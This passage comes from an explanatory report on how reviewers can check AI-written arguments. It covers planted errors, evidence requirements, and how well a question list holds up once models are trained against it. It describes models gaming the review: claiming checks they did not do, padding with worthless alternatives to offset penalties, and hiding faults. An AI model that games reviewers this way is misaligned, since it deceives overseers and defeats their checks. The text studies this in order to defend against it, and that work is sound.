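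Asking fewer questions should help most. Companies can also keep the few questions that matter for almost every argument and vary the rest, so that reviewers can't answer from habit. There is little direct evidence that varying the questions works.

Requiring evidence is probably a stronger safeguard. To answer the question about step 3, the reviewer would have to name the check and say which agent's runs it used, rather than just write "The monitor is reliable", and in doing so she would discover the gap. This takes longer. At two minutes per question, 1,000 questions would take 33 hours, so a company that wants evidence has to be selective about its questions.

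Companies can also measure whether reviewers are still paying attention by planting errors in some reports and removing the errors before anyone makes a decision. They also need to include inferences known to be sound, to count false alarms. One reviewer's results will be imprecise for a long time. If she catches six of ten planted errors, her true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 88%. If she catches 30 of 50, the range narrows to 45% to 74%.

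Planted errors may also be easier or harder to spot than real ones. For this reason, Pandit and colleagues used only mistakes that models had made naturally. A company could do the same by saving real errors it discovered late and placing them in future reports. These would include some that reviewers had missed, which are the most useful to practise on.

### When a model trains against the list

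Developers might also train models to produce arguments that pass the review. This could improve the arguments if, for example, a model learned to check for leaked test answers before claiming an improvement. But training rewards whatever satisfies the reviewer, and a convincing sentence about having checked may satisfy her as well as a real check would.

Suppose sound arguments initially have a good answer to some question 90% of the time and unsound ones 50% of the time. A good answer is then 1.8 times as likely from a sound argument as from an unsound one. If training raises these rates to 98% and 94%, the ratio falls to 1.04, and reviewers will see good answers more often but learn almost nothing from them about whether an argument is sound.

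*TRACE* warns that if developers trained a model on the combined score, the model could list worthless alternative explanations to gain points for considering alternatives, and so offset the points it lost for overstated conclusions. The design has a rule that some faults block acceptance whatever the total score, so a model couldn't offset those faults this way, but it could still learn to make them harder to see.

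Keeping some questions secret helps for a while, but if a company keeps retraining a model until its reports pass, it selects for models that satisfy the hidden questions, even though nobody showed them to the model. Rewording the questions won't do much on its own, because a model that has learned to give a smooth answer about rival explanations can give one however the reviewer phrases the question.

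An answer is harder to fake when it depends on something the model does not control. For example, a model can easily write that it considered other explanations for the fall in cheating, but if it has no access to the sample or the readers' notes, it can't easily change what independent readers find in 100 randomly chosen runs. Reviewers should therefore prefer questions that somebody can settle with a log, a rerun or a fresh sample, and treat the model's own replies as suggestions about where to look.

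Companies can also test whether verdicts depend on evidence. *TRACE* proposes removing the decisive evidence from a record, which should change the verdict, and separately rewording the rhetoric, which should leave the verdict the same. In the cheating example, a reviewer who still accepts step 3 after someone deletes the readers' findings was not relying on them.

The most direct way to check whether the list of questions still works is to test it on arguments with known errors. After each round of training, reviewers could use the list to judge new arguments from the same model, including some that experts know are unsound. If the unsound arguments start to pass as often as the sound ones, the list no longer works, however good the answers look. The test covers only errors that the experts can recognise, so it could miss the ones that training has made hardest to see.
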